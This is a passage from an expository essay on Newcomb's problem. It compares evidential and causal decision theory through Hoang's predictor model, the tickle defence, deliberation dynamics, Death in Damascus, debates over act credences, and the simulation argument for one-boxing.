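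Subtracting the second probability from the first gives σ²/*p* + σ²/(1 − *p*), which simplifies to σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Comparing this gap with *r*/*R* proves the theorem.

That final comparison is the general condition, with the covariance equal to σ² under Hoang's assumptions. The variance of the agent's choice, *p*(1 − *p*), is the sum of σ², which the agent expects the predictor's extra data to remove, and the average of ω(1 − ω), which the agent expects to remain even for the predictor. The gap is therefore the share of the agent's uncertainty about its own choice that it expects the extra data to remove. With the usual prizes, EDT favours one-boxing when that share exceeds a thousandth.

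The theorem also explains why the gap was 1/(*n* + 3) when the agent watched *n* members of its own category choose, however they chose, and the predictor knew the category's true one-boxing rate. That predictor fits Hoang's model, with the true rate as its forecast. The observed choices affect both *p* and σ², but the ratio σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)) depends only on *n*.

### How small an advantage is enough

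For an evenly divided agent and the usual prizes, σ² has to be at least 0.00025, so the standard deviation σ is about 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. Suppose the agent puts its chance of one-boxing at 50% and thinks the predictor's forecast is equally likely to be 48.4% or 51.6%. Under EDT, the two acts then have almost exactly the same expected value, and any wider spread favours one-boxing. This predictor would be right about 50.05% of the time.

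It's easy to imagine someone with that much extra information. Hoang suggests a philosopher who has posed Newcomb's problem to generations of students and has learned to guess their reactions.

The necessary spread depends on the agent's confidence and on the prizes:

| Agent's credence in one-boxing | σ needed if the small prize is a thousandth of the large one | σ needed if it is a tenth |
|---|---|---|
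| 0.5 | 1.6 points | 15.8 points |
| 0.9 | 0.9 points | 9.5 points |
| 0.99 | 0.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 0.999 | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |

*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) uses prizes of $1 and $10, so the last column applies to its version. It models an imperfect predictor in notation that resembles a short computer program. The program draws a prediction and a choice independently, each with even odds. It then keeps four fifths of the probability of each outcome where the two match, and one fifth where they differ. After rescaling, the opaque box is full with probability 0.8 given one-boxing and 0.2 given two-boxing, so one-boxing is worth $8 on average and two-boxing $3.

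This calculation assumes the correlation without specifying what the predictor has learned or what the agent knows about itself. In Hoang's model, a gap of 0.6 would have to come from the predictor's data. For an evenly divided agent, that would take a σ of about 39 points, for instance with forecasts of 11% and 89%. This is a much stronger assumption about the predictor than "slightly better informed than the agent", although both lead EDT to one-box.

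The figure of 1.6 points also depends on Hoang's weighted coin. According to Neal, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a similar rule for agents who randomise, under which the predictor's accuracy can be as low as one half. A more conventional predictor would fill the box whenever it thought one-boxing was more likely. Against an evenly divided agent, its forecasts would need to be only 0.05 points above or below 50%, because even a tiny difference in confidence would determine whether the box was full or empty.

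But the predictor's extra knowledge matters to EDT only if it affects what goes into the box, and under the conventional rule sometimes it doesn't. If the agent knows that the forecast is either 90% or 99%, it knows that the box is full. EDT then recommends two-boxing, even though the predictor knows considerably more about the agent's choice than the agent does. Under Hoang's rule, with the two forecasts equally likely, the gap would be about 0.04 and EDT would recommend one-boxing.

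### From equal data to near-omniscience

If the predictor has the same data and prior as the agent, its forecast must equal *p*, so the agent can work it out. Then σ² is zero, and EDT recommends two-boxing for any positive *r*. This is Hoang's first corollary, and it holds however accurate the predictor is.

For example, suppose that half of all participants have a background that makes them 99.5% likely to take one box, and the other half have one that makes them 0.5% likely to do so. Each participant knows which background she has, and so does the predictor, which has no other useful information. It fills the box with probability 0.995 for the first half and 0.005 for the second. Across all participants, its predictions are correct for about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. For a participant in the first half, though, the box has a 99.5% chance of being full whatever she does, so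 EDT values one-boxing at $995,000 and two-boxing at $996,000.

If the onlooker watched only the first half, the predictor would still be right 99% of the time overall, but only because nearly everybody in that half takes one box. It would correctly predict one in two hundred of the few who take both. Neal reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi took "highly accurate" to mean overall accuracy, and concluded that Newcomb's problem had no determinate solution because EDT needs the predictor's accuracy for each act.

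At the other extreme, Hoang calls a predictor δ-omniscient if the agent is sure that its forecast won't fall between δ and 1 − δ. The uncertainty that such a predictor is left with, the average of ω(1 − ω), can be no more than δ(1 − δ). The gap is therefore at least

$$1 - \frac{\delta(1-\delta)}{p(1-p)}$$

For an evenly divided agent and δ = 0.01, the gap is at least 0.96, so EDT would recommend leaving behind a visible box containing $950,000. As δ goes to zero, the gap approaches 1, and EDT favours one-boxing whenever the opaque box can hold more than the visible one. Hoang's own proof uses a looser bound, in which σ² falls short of *p*(1 − *p*) by roughly 3δ at most, but it has the same limit.

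The corollary requires δ to be small *compared with* *p* and 1 − *p*. The 99% predictor shows why, since its forecasts are always 0.005 or 0.995, which makes it 0.01-omniscient, but its confidence gives participants no reason to one-box because they are already exactly as sure of their own choices.

Hoang proves that, between the two extremes, additional data cannot lower σ². The new variance is the old one plus the average variance of the new forecast around the old forecast. Suppose an agent at 50% expects a questionnaire to move the forecast to 40% or 60%. The variance is 0.01 and the gap is 0.04. If a brain scan would then move either forecast up or down by 30 points, with equal chances, the variance rises to 0.10 and the gap to 0.4.

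### A predictor with a different prior

The argument of authority depends on the common prior. Suppose an astrologer knows everything an evenly divided agent knows about itself, and also knows the agent's star sign. Depending on the sign, the astrologer forecasts either a 90% or a 10% chance of one-boxing. The agent considers these forecasts equally likely, so σ is 40 points, and Hoang's formula would give a gap of 0.64. But the agent thinks that star signs have nothing to do with choices, so in its view the astrologer has more data but doesn't know any more about the choice. On learning that the forecast was 90%, the agent would still put its chance of one-boxing at 50%. The true gap is therefore zero, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

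Hoang's formula can also understate the gap. Suppose a cautious predictor's forecast is 40% or 60%, again with equal chances, but the agent thinks that people with those forecasts one-box 10% and 90% of the time. The formula gives a gap of 0.04, but the true gap is 0.16. In general, if the agent would move to a credence *f*(ω) on learning the forecast ω, the covariance of choice and filling is the covariance of *f*(ω) with ω. The common prior guarantees that *f*(ω) = ω, so the covariance is then σ².

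An agent can trust a forecaster without adopting its exact figures. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) sets out a weaker standard from Dorst and colleagues (2021). For an event, it requires that if the agent learns that the forecaster's probability is at least *t*, the agent's own probability is then at least *t*, whatever the value of *t*. The cautious predictor meets this standard, but the astrologer doesn't. If an agent trusts the predictor in this sense about both one-boxing and two-boxing, and is unsure what the forecast is, the covariance must be positive. Whether it is large enough to justify leaving the small prize depends on *f*.

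Hoang proposes to relax the common-prior assumption by giving the agent a probability distribution over the predictor's possible priors. He conjectures that EDT would still favour one-boxing if the agent gave the predictor's actual prior some positive probability and believed the predictor was close enough to omniscient. He hasn't proved this, and he would first have to change his definition of near-omniscience, which refers only to how extreme the forecasts are. That is enough with a common prior, because the agent must then expect extreme forecasts to be accurate. Without a common prior, an astrologer who was certain about everybody would also satisfy the definition.

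### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Hoang also assumes that the predictor has all the agent's data. If the agent has all the predictor's data instead, the earlier proof for the simple case applies, with the coin toss as the noise, and EDT recommends two-boxing. Hoang points out that the toss might not be independent of the choice if a third party with still more data had tampered with the coin. The agent's choice would then be evidence about what the third party knew, and so about what is in the box.

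In the most realistic case, the agent and the predictor each have data the other lacks. The argument of authority fails here because the agent would have its own reasons to depart from the forecast. Hoang does not work out the mathematics, but he still expects two-boxing to look better the more data the agent has compared with the predictor. The covariance condition can be used to test this because it needs neither of his assumptions.

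Suppose that half of all people have a hidden trait, visible only on a brain scan, that makes them somewhat more likely to take one box. Independently of the trait, half of all people feel strongly drawn to one box and the other half to both. Among those drawn to one box, 95% with the trait and 85% without it take one box. Among those drawn to both boxes, the figures are 15% and 5%. The predictor can see the trait but not the inclination. It therefore puts the chance of one-boxing at 55% for people with the trait and 45% for people without it, and fills the box when the trait is present. It correctly predicts the choices of 55% of one-boxers and 55% of two-boxers.

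Now take a participant who feels drawn to one box and has no idea whether she has the trait. Her credence in one-boxing is 0.9. If she had to guess her own choice, she would be right 90% of the time, so she can predict herself much better than the predictor can. Even so, her choice is evidence about the trait:

$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{one-boxing}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.9} \approx 0.53 \qquad P(\text{full} \mid \text{two-boxing}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.1} = 0.25$$

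EDT values one-boxing at about $528,000 and two-boxing at $251,000. The comparison with the 99% predictor is stark:

| Predictor | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Participant's P(full) given one-boxing | Participant's P(full) given two-boxing | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only facts the participant knows | 99% | 99% | 0.995 | 0.995 | Both boxes |
| Uses a trait hidden from the participant | 55% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.25 | One box |

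In the second case, knowing her inclination makes one-boxing look better to the participant. If she didn't know it, her credence in one-boxing would be 0.5, and the probability of a full box would be 0.55 if she took one box and 0.45 if she took both, a gap of 0.10. The gap grows to 0.28 when she learns that she is drawn to one box, and it would grow by the same amount if she learned that she was drawn to both.

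In the formula, the covariance between choice and filling stays at 0.025, because her inclination is no evidence about the trait. But she is now much surer of what she will do, so *p*(1 − *p*) falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Two-boxing would now surprise her, which makes it stronger evidence that the trait is absent.

This can even reverse EDT's recommendation. If the visible box held $200,000, EDT would recommend taking both boxes to a participant who didn't know her inclination, because a gap of 0.10 is below the required 0.2. Once she learned her inclination, whichever it was, EDT would recommend taking only one. So Hoang's expectation is wrong as a general rule, though it is right about information that the predictor also has. In his model, if the agent learns part of the predictor's data, the gap may rise after some findings, but it can't rise after every possible one.

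Real participants have far more private information than a single inclination. In another of Neal's simulations with private groups, the participant knows her category and her group but not how common either is. She suspects that one category is larger than the other, and likewise one group, and she expects two-boxing to be more popular. The predictor is right 70% of the time for both acts, and those rates alone would give a gap of 0.4. Her own probabilities give a gap between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on her category and group, and even the smallest gap is more than three hundred times the minimum for one-boxing under EDT.

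## Can an agent know its own choice that well before making it?

EDT recommends taking both boxes to an agent that already has all the information behind the prediction. In the early 1980s Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its standard form, and Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent can always get that information by examining its own mind. If they were right, EDT and CDT would agree about Newcomb's problem however good the predictor was.

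### The smoking lesion

In the usual version of the smoking case, a lesion rather than a gene causes both cancer and an urge to smoke. CDT recommends smoking to anyone who would enjoy it, since smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smokers are more likely to have the lesion.

Suppose that half the population has the lesion. The urge affects 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it. The smoking rate is 80% among people who feel the urge and 20% among those who don't. So 74% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 26% of abstainers, which makes abstaining very good news to someone who knows only these figures.

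But people usually know whether they want a cigarette. Someone who feels the urge has a 90% chance of having the lesion, and that chance stays at 90% whether she smokes or not, because in this example the lesion affects smoking only through the urge. For someone who doesn't feel the urge, the chance is 10% either way. Under EDT, both may therefore smoke if they would enjoy it.

This is called the *tickle defence*, after an imaginary tickle. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) places the tickle in the agent's little finger. The agent feels it exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box, so the agent can't learn anything more about the box from its own choice.

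Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the general form of the argument. Let *T* be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If the lesion can influence the act only through *T*, then

$$P(\text{smoke} \mid \text{lesion}, T) = P(\text{smoke} \mid \text{no lesion}, T)$$

Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so the act is no evidence about the lesion either:

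$$P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{smoke}, T) = P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{abstain}, T)$$

The argument depends entirely on the first equation. If the lesion also weakened people's ability to stick to a decision not to smoke, smoking would be evidence of the lesion even to someone who knew exactly how strong her urge was.

### From tickles to metatickles

People don't always notice their urges, so Eells replaced the urge with a *metatickle*, a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires. In Newcomb's problem, something about the agent's mind presumably causes both the prediction and the choice. Eells assumed that this common cause affects a rational agent's choice only by giving the agent beliefs and desires that make one act look best. An agent that knows those beliefs and desires then learns nothing more about the box from its act.

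The assumption leaves out differences in how people reason, which a Newcomb predictor is especially likely to detect. As Khan notes, Eells thought the agent could ignore these differences, because whatever had made it rational, such as its training, would overwhelm the influence of the common cause. That is reasonable when the common cause is a lesion, but not when a predictor looks for signs of the training itself. Neal adds that Eells treats every participant as rational, and that the resulting probabilities violate condition (k), so his agents no longer face the standard problem.

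The agent's beliefs and desires also change as it deliberates, so it is unclear which ones it has to know. Jeffrey's answer was the final ones, because the agent acts on those. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes the process Eells had in mind. The agent works out the expected values and begins to lean towards one act. It treats this inclination as new evidence, recalculates, adjusts the inclination, and repeats this until nothing changes. Eells believed that by then the act would no longer be evidence about anything it didn't cause.

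The philosopher Brian Skyrms tested this with a simple model. The agent's act credence in one-boxing, *p*, rises whenever one-boxing has the higher evidential value and falls whenever two-boxing does. The result depends on the gap, the difference that the choice makes to the probability of a full box. If deliberation changes only *p*, the gap stays constant, and an agent facing a 90% predictor becomes certain that it will one-box. To represent Eells's idea, Skyrms assumed instead that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

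Even then the agent doesn't end up two-boxing. Suppose the gap is 3.2 × *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.8 when *p* is 0.5. EDT favours one-boxing while the gap is above 0.001, so *p* rises from 0.5 to about 99.97%, where the two acts have equal value and deliberation stops. If *p* went any higher, two-boxing would look better and *p* would fall again. The agent is, in Skyrms's phrase (quoted by Huttegger), "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". On these figures, it would reach two-boxing only if it began with less than a 0.03% credence in one-boxing.

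Eells replied with a model in which agents also feel some urgency to decide, which drives them out of this indecision. Huttegger objects that impatience is not part of EDT. If an agent two-boxes because it is in a hurry, that doesn't show that EDT agrees with causal decision theory.

### Letting the correlation fade

Huttegger drops Skyrms's assumption that the gap depends on how certain the agent is of its act. Eells's idea was that the correlation disappears as the agent learns about itself, and an agent can learn a great deal about itself while remaining undecided. The new model therefore tracks three quantities separately: *p*, the probability *f*₁ of a full box given one-boxing, and the probability *f*₂ of a full box given two-boxing. They change according to two rules:

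- *p* rises if one-boxing has the higher evidential value and falls if two-boxing does. With the usual prizes, it rises when *f*₁ − *f*₂ is above 0.001 and falls when the difference is below 0.001.
- *f*₁ and *f*₂ move towards each other, and once they are equal they stay equal.

An agent that starts evenly divided, with *f*₁ = 0.9 and *f*₂ = 0.1, at first leans towards one box. But the gap between *f*₁ and *f*₂ keeps shrinking, and when it falls below 0.001 the agent starts to lean towards both boxes. The agent can no longer settle where the acts are equally good, because it keeps learning about itself there and the gap keeps closing. It ends up certain that it will take both boxes. Huttegger shows that this happens from almost every starting point and doesn't depend on the exact speeds.

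The agent's final belief about the box depends on the details. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ always add up to 1, as they do for an equally accurate predictor, both end at 0.5. If instead the agent comes to think, as it grows sure of two-boxing, that the predictor must have foreseen this, both end at zero, but its choice is the same as in the first case.

With the usual prizes, self-knowledge has to shrink the gap from 0.8 to below 0.001, a factor of more than 800. If the visible box held $100,000, a factor of just over eight would be enough.

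The process can also be very slow. The evidential advantage of one-boxing starts at $799,000, whereas the advantage of two-boxing never exceeds $1,000 while *f*₁ is at least as large as *f*₂. Suppose the gap between *f*₁ and *f*₂ halves every minute and the logarithm of the agent's odds changes in proportion to the difference in value, as in the widely used replicator equation. An agent that starts evenly divided begins to move back towards two-boxing after just under ten minutes, but needs about nineteen hours to return to even odds. For most of that time EDT favours two-boxing while the agent still expects to one-box. Huttegger intends the model as an idealisation with no limit on time, so its slowness doesn't refute it, but it is a poor guide to what an agent would believe after an hour's thought.

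A more serious doubt about the second rule is that self-knowledge can widen the gap as well as narrow it. For the participant whose hidden trait showed only on a brain scan, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.28 when she noticed her own inclination, because the predictor was using something other than that inclination. The second rule in effect assumes that the agent can learn by reflection everything the predictor relied on. If that is true, the screening-off proof already gives the result. The model adds an account of how an agent might learn all this, but no reason to think that an agent can.

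### Problems where neither act dominates

Khan accepts the result for Newcomb's problem and asks whether it extends to *Death in Damascus*. Death has reliably predicted whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and has arranged to meet her in that city. She can stay in Damascus or pay a small cost to flee to Aleppo.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
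| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death predicts with 99% accuracy, EDT recommends staying, since she will probably die anyway and may as well save the fare. CDT gives no stable advice. Once she is confident that she will stay, she expects Death to be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but once she is confident that she will flee, staying looks better. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, recommend settling at the point where the two acts are equally good. Khan gives the probability of fleeing at that point as 0.474, but with these payoffs and a 99% accurate Death it is 0.449.

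Let *d*₁ be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and *d*₂ the probability that Death is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10*d*₁ and fleeing is worth 9 − 10*d*₂, so EDT favours staying when *d*₁ + *d*₂ is above 0.9. In Newcomb's problem, the verdict depends on the difference between two conditional probabilities, and deliberation removes that difference. Here it depends on their sum, which stays constant if the two probabilities approach each other at equal speed. A traveller who starts with *d*₁ = 0.01 and *d*₂ = 0.99 ends with both at 0.5, and stays. One who thinks Death is only 80% accurate about people who flee starts with 0.01 and 0.80, and flees. Either traveller would end up where Joyce's theory would put her only by a coincidence of starting points and speeds.

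Khan concludes that the attempt at reconciliation failed for problems of this kind. But part of the disagreement comes from giving the two agents different beliefs. The evidential traveller has stopped regarding her act as evidence about Death's appointment, while the causal one still does. A causal traveller who also arrived at 0.5 would value staying at 5 and fleeing at 4, so would stay too.

Sobel's popcorn case is harder to explain away. A filmgoer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She also believes that a subliminal message flashes on the screen when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that she will almost certainly not go to the lobby unless the message influences her. A wasted trip would be very annoying. CDT recommends staying in her seat, because there is probably no popcorn. EDT recommends going, because going would be a sign of popcorn. As she deliberates,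 she becomes more confident that she will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn. Her act may then stop being evidence, but only after her deliberation has convinced her that there is popcorn, so EDT still recommends going.

This objection doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the agent has come to believe about the box. The agreement that Eells and Jeffrey wanted therefore depends on dominance as well as self-knowledge.

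### A predictor that foresees the final choice

The main objection to the tickle defence in Newcomb's problem itself is that an inclination isn't a choice. Suppose half of the participants first feel drawn to one box and half to both, and four in five of each group follow that feeling. A predictor that detects only the first feeling will correctly predict the choices of 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. A participant who notices that she is drawn to one box can infer that the opaque box is full, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

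Now suppose that another predictor has the same record but ignores first feelings and foresees final choices, with 80% accuracy whatever the participant felt at first. For a participant who feels drawn to one box, the opaque box still has a 0.8 chance of being full if she one-boxes and a 0.2 chance if she two-boxes. EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, whatever her first inclination. Noticing her later inclinations wouldn't change these values either, if the predictor is equally good at foreseeing where those will lead.

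Huttegger accepts that the reconciliation can fail when the agent believes that the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides. He says such an agent lacks *integrity*, meaning that something other than its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it endorses helps to determine its choice. He argues that it is natural for decision theory to assume integrity. David Lewis had already objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who can't tell how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of EDT and CDT. He also borrows Stalnaker's point that an agent can hardly act on beliefs it has no access to, and that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs.

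But an agent with perfect integrity can still know less than the predictor. The predictor may have run through the agent's whole deliberation in advance and seen where it ends. The agent knows its present beliefs, its desires and its decision rule, and nothing hidden influences it, but it hasn't finished thinking. Until it does, the predictor knows something about the choice that the agent doesn't, and the choice remains evidence about what is in the box.

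### Can a deliberating agent have credences about its own acts?

All of these models give the agent a probability for its own act while it is still choosing. Some philosophers deny that this makes sense. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Isaac Levi holds that a deliberating agent may not assign probabilities to its available options. He credits Wolfgang Spohn, who published a similar view in 1977.

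*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, by Wlodek Rabinowicz, sets out their argument from betting. On a common view, someone's probability for an event is tied to the price at which they would bet on it. Suppose a customer prefers tea to coffee by 20 cents' worth, and somebody offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she orders coffee. She should buy the ticket and order coffee if the ticket costs less than 80 cents, and decline it and order tea if it costs more. The price at which she switches therefore depends on how much she prefers tea, not on how likely she thought she was to order coffee.

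Spohn and Levi add that probabilities for an agent's own acts would be useless to it, because it chooses by comparing what the acts are worth, not how likely it is to perform them.

The betting argument shows that bets are a bad way to measure act credences, but not that there are no act credences to measure, just as a thermometer that warms the water doesn't show that the water has no temperature. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the arguments from betting and uselessness, along with others based on agency and decision theory, and proposes several theoretical roles for act credences. According to Vavova's summary, he charges that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences.

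Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, thinks that deliberating agents can have beliefs about their own acts, but that these beliefs are unusual because they are so closely tied to the immediate causes of the act that an agent can create evidence about what it will do. This evidence outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states. Joyce does not side with the tickle defence, however, and concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and real counterexamples to EDT.

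Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that much of the dispute is about words. They say Levi's slogan holds if credences are defined by betting behaviour, following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, but that a trivial extension of the same model makes the slogan false. They also argue that Joyce's position is close to the one he rejects, once his uses of "intention", "prediction" and "belief" are clear.

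Ramsey held that a person making a choice must regard it as irrelevant to any past event, though other people may treat it as a sign of the past. If rationality required this, EDT would recommend two-boxing whenever the prediction had already been made. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, considers an argument for the requirement based on a gambling addict. Her past lapses are evidence that she will gamble tonight, but they give her no reason to. If, while she deliberates, the question of what she *will* do is the same as the question of what she *should* do, then her past lapses can't bear on either. Ahmed answers that "I will gamble" can express a prediction or an intention, and that she has to ignore such evidence only when forming the intention.

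In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz also rejects the requirement, but doubts that the two questions are equivalent. Someone who isn't sure of being rational may well expect to do one thing while believing that she ought to do another. He and Ahmed seem right about this. If a reliable predictor expected one-boxing, the agent is more likely to one-box, even though the prediction gives her no incentive to do so.

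The dispute matters less for the two-boxing verdict than for the models of deliberation. The screening-off proof compares only the probabilities of a full box given each act, and a supporter of Levi could treat those conditional probabilities as basic instead of deriving them from probabilities for the acts. But the model in which *p* rises and falls can't do without probabilities for the acts.

Amanda Askell suggests a weaker thesis in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). If an agent is free to choose between its options, it won't *always* be possible to predict its choice, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if it uses no random device. For example, an agent determined to do the opposite of whatever it predicts can't correctly predict its own choice. A predictor that keeps its forecast secret is better placed than the agent, whose own forecast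 becomes part of its deliberation and can change what it chooses.

### When the agent already knows what it will do

At the end of deliberation the agent has the opposite problem. If it is certain that it will take both boxes, the evidential expected value of one-boxing is undefined, because the formula conditions on an act with probability zero. The self-knowledge that was supposed to make EDT agree with CDT therefore leaves EDT unable to compare the two options.

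Huttegger deals with this by continuity, setting the conditional probability at certainty to its limit as the agent approaches certainty. Another method keeps every act possible, for instance by having the agent choose at random one time in a thousand. Betting arguments against decision rules rely on the same method. Every act then has a value, but the value of an unlikely act depends entirely on what would cause it and whether the predictor could have foreseen that cause.

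Suppose an agent has decided to take both boxes, but one time in a thousand its hand slips and it takes only the opaque one. If the predictor foresees the decision but can't foresee slips, the opaque box is empty whether or not the hand slips, so one-boxing is worth nothing and two-boxing is worth $1,000. If the predictor also foresees slips, the opaque box is full only when the hand slips, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. The figures would be the same if slips happened once in a billion times, so it matters whether the predictor can foresee them, however rare they are.

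Jeffrey built a rule on the distinction between deciding and acting. It tells the agent to make a *ratifiable* decision, one that still looks at least as good as the alternatives when the agent supposes it has made that decision. If the predictor can't foresee slips between decision and act, only two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent that had decided on one box would think the opaque box was full whatever it did, and would prefer to take both. Only one-boxing is ratifiable if the predictor can foresee the slips.

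Bas van Fraassen pointed out the corresponding problem in the prisoner's dilemma. If whatever makes one prisoner depart from a decision tends to make the other depart in the same direction, each prisoner's act remains evidence about the other's, even when both know their own decisions. Jeffrey thought that his rule gave the wrong answer in this case, and by 1983 he no longer claimed that it solved all such problems. Sobel finds the case far-fetched because the things that could stop someone acting on a firm decision, such as a brain haemorrhage, are unlikely to strike both prisoners together. A similar correlation is less far-fetched when a predictor has modelled the agent right up to the moment of acting.

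*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) shows that Eells's defence also depends on what the agent believes about slips between its choice and its act. An agent that knows its beliefs, desires and deliberation completely has screened off only its *choice* from what is in the box. To screen off its *act*, it must also believe that its slips are unrelated to the contents. Eells and Elliott Sober defended that belief as a condition for applying decision theory at all, since an agent whose act will match the correlation however it deliberates has no use for advice. Armendt replies that this is true only in the extreme case, because an agent that slips once in a thousand times still controls what it does the other 999 times and has good reason to want the right answer.

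### What did Shafir and Tversky's participants know?

Whether real people know themselves well enough for the tickle defence to apply is partly an empirical question. The best-known evidence is Shafir and Tversky's experiment, in which 26 of 40 people (65%) took one box after being told that a program had predicted their choice. The program was fictitious. The study, reported in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), was designed mainly to test how people choose in prisoner's dilemmas when they don't know what the other player has done. The Newcomb problem came at the end, as a last chance to earn points. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 or nothing. For a participant who applied the program's supposed accuracies to herself, EDT values Box B alone at 230 points and both boxes at 62.5.

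Ahmed suggests that the participants thought the program worked by identifying whatever caused their initial inclinations. If so, they already knew what the prediction was based on, since they could feel those inclinations. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does, and the experiment wouldn't be a genuine Newcomb problem. Neal accepts the inference but sees little reason to think the participants understood the program that way. The instructions mentioned only a "pattern" of preferences across dozens of answers, and a participant could easily have thought this pattern would reveal her final choice, including any change of mind.

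If Ahmed is right, the 26 people who make up the 65% made a choice that both rules reject, but if Neal is right, they may have done what EDT recommends. Shafir and Tversky instead explained the choice by what they called quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as though their choice could influence something already settled, without really believing that it can.

Neal also lists reasons to be cautious about the result. The points at stake were worth around a dollar. The whole session, including dozens of earlier questions, took about 40 minutes, so nobody deliberated for long. We also have too little information to tell whether the participants had good reason to apply the program's supposed record to themselves.

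The rule that Shafir and Tversky fitted afterwards was about 70% accurate, which would probably have been good enough for a real version of Newcomb's problem. With prizes of 20 and 250 points, Lewis's threshold is only 0.54, so the rule's true accuracy could be well below 70% and still be high enough. But the participants could not have known the rule, or they could have worked out the prediction from their own earlier answers.

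## What do causal, functional and policy-based rules recommend?

Under EDT, a predictor's method matters only insofar as it affects what the agent can't work out. Under the other rules, the verdict also depends on how the agent's reasoning is connected to the prediction, which can differ completely between two predictors with the same track record. A predictor might use statistics about people like the agent, scan the agent's inclinations before the agent has finished deciding, or run the agent's own reasoning in advance.

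### CDT when the predictor uses statistics or a scan

CDT recommends taking both boxes when the prediction comes from statistics, because the agent's choice changes neither the data about other people nor the facts that put the agent in a category. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. A predictor who is right 80% of the time there might be using church membership lists, library records, restaurant orders or bowling scores. A participant could hardly work out which of these connects her choice with the prediction, but under CDT she doesn't have to, because taking both boxes gains her an extra $1,000 whatever the connection is.

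One-boxers are still richer on average, and Neal's two-category predictor shows why. Two-boxers average $1,000 more than one-boxers within each category, but one-boxers average more when the categories are combined, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It occurs because 73% of one-boxers belong to the category whose boxes are always full, compared with 11% of two-boxers, though choosing one box does not put anyone in that category.

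In the impersonal problem, where everyone in a population finds the same thing in the opaque box, two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers around them. Neal notes that, oddly, the two-boxers expect to be poor and the one-boxers rich, since each takes her own choice as a sign of what the majority does. One-boxers are more likely to live in a population where the opaque boxes are full, so a one-boxer can reply that the fair comparison is between populations. But her choice doesn't move her to a different population.

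CDT also recommends taking both boxes when the predictor scans inclinations, because the scan is over by the time the agent deliberates, and changing her mind won't alter what it found. This holds even if the scan detected a trait that she can't detect herself, the situation in which EDT may recommend taking only one box. CDT's advice here therefore doesn't depend on whether the agent or the predictor knows more.

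Wolfgang Spohn would dispute this. According to Neal, Spohn argued in 2011 that a participant has in effect decided before the prediction, even if she has never considered the question, because thinking about it only reveals a view she already held. If so, a good enough scan detects the decision itself, and the decision causes the predictor to fill the box. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reverse it. The objection seems right for a scan of first feelings, which some people go on to overrule, but less convincing for a predictor that also tracks the reconsideration.

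### When the agent might be the simulation

Neal thinks a predictor could be right 99.99% of the time only by simulating each participant's thoughts in detail, because a choice might depend on a memory that happens to surface or a pencil lead that breaks during a calculation. The predictor would have to measure the participant's brain, simulate her deliberating in a copy of the room, and fill the real box according to the simulated choice. Simulating a human this way may be impossible, since quantum physics rules out a perfect copy and nobody knows whether a rougher one would be good enough. A program on an ordinary computer would be easy to duplicate, but Neal sets that case aside because he is asking how people should choose.

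Lewis suggested in 1979 that a predictor could make a replica of him and watch what it did. Neal points out that if the simulated participant has the same thoughts as the real one, someone deliberating in front of the boxes can't tell which of the two she is. Neal finds it strange that so many discussions mention simulation without noticing this.

This changes the causal calculation. If she is the real participant, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulated one, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty, so taking one box gains the real participant $1,000,000, whatever the real participant then does. Neal gives the two possibilities equal probability and assumes that she wants the real participant to have the money in either case:

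$$\mathrm{cdt}(\text{one-boxing}) - \mathrm{cdt}(\text{two-boxing}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1{,}000) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000{,}000) = 499{,}500$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking one box, and this doesn't require backward causation. Two-boxing no longer dominates, because the agent can't be sure that the predictor has already filled the box.

The argument doesn't require even odds. If *s* is her probability of being the simulation, one-boxing has the higher causal value when 1,000,000 × *s* is greater than 1,000 × (1 − *s*), which is true whenever *s* is above 1/1001.

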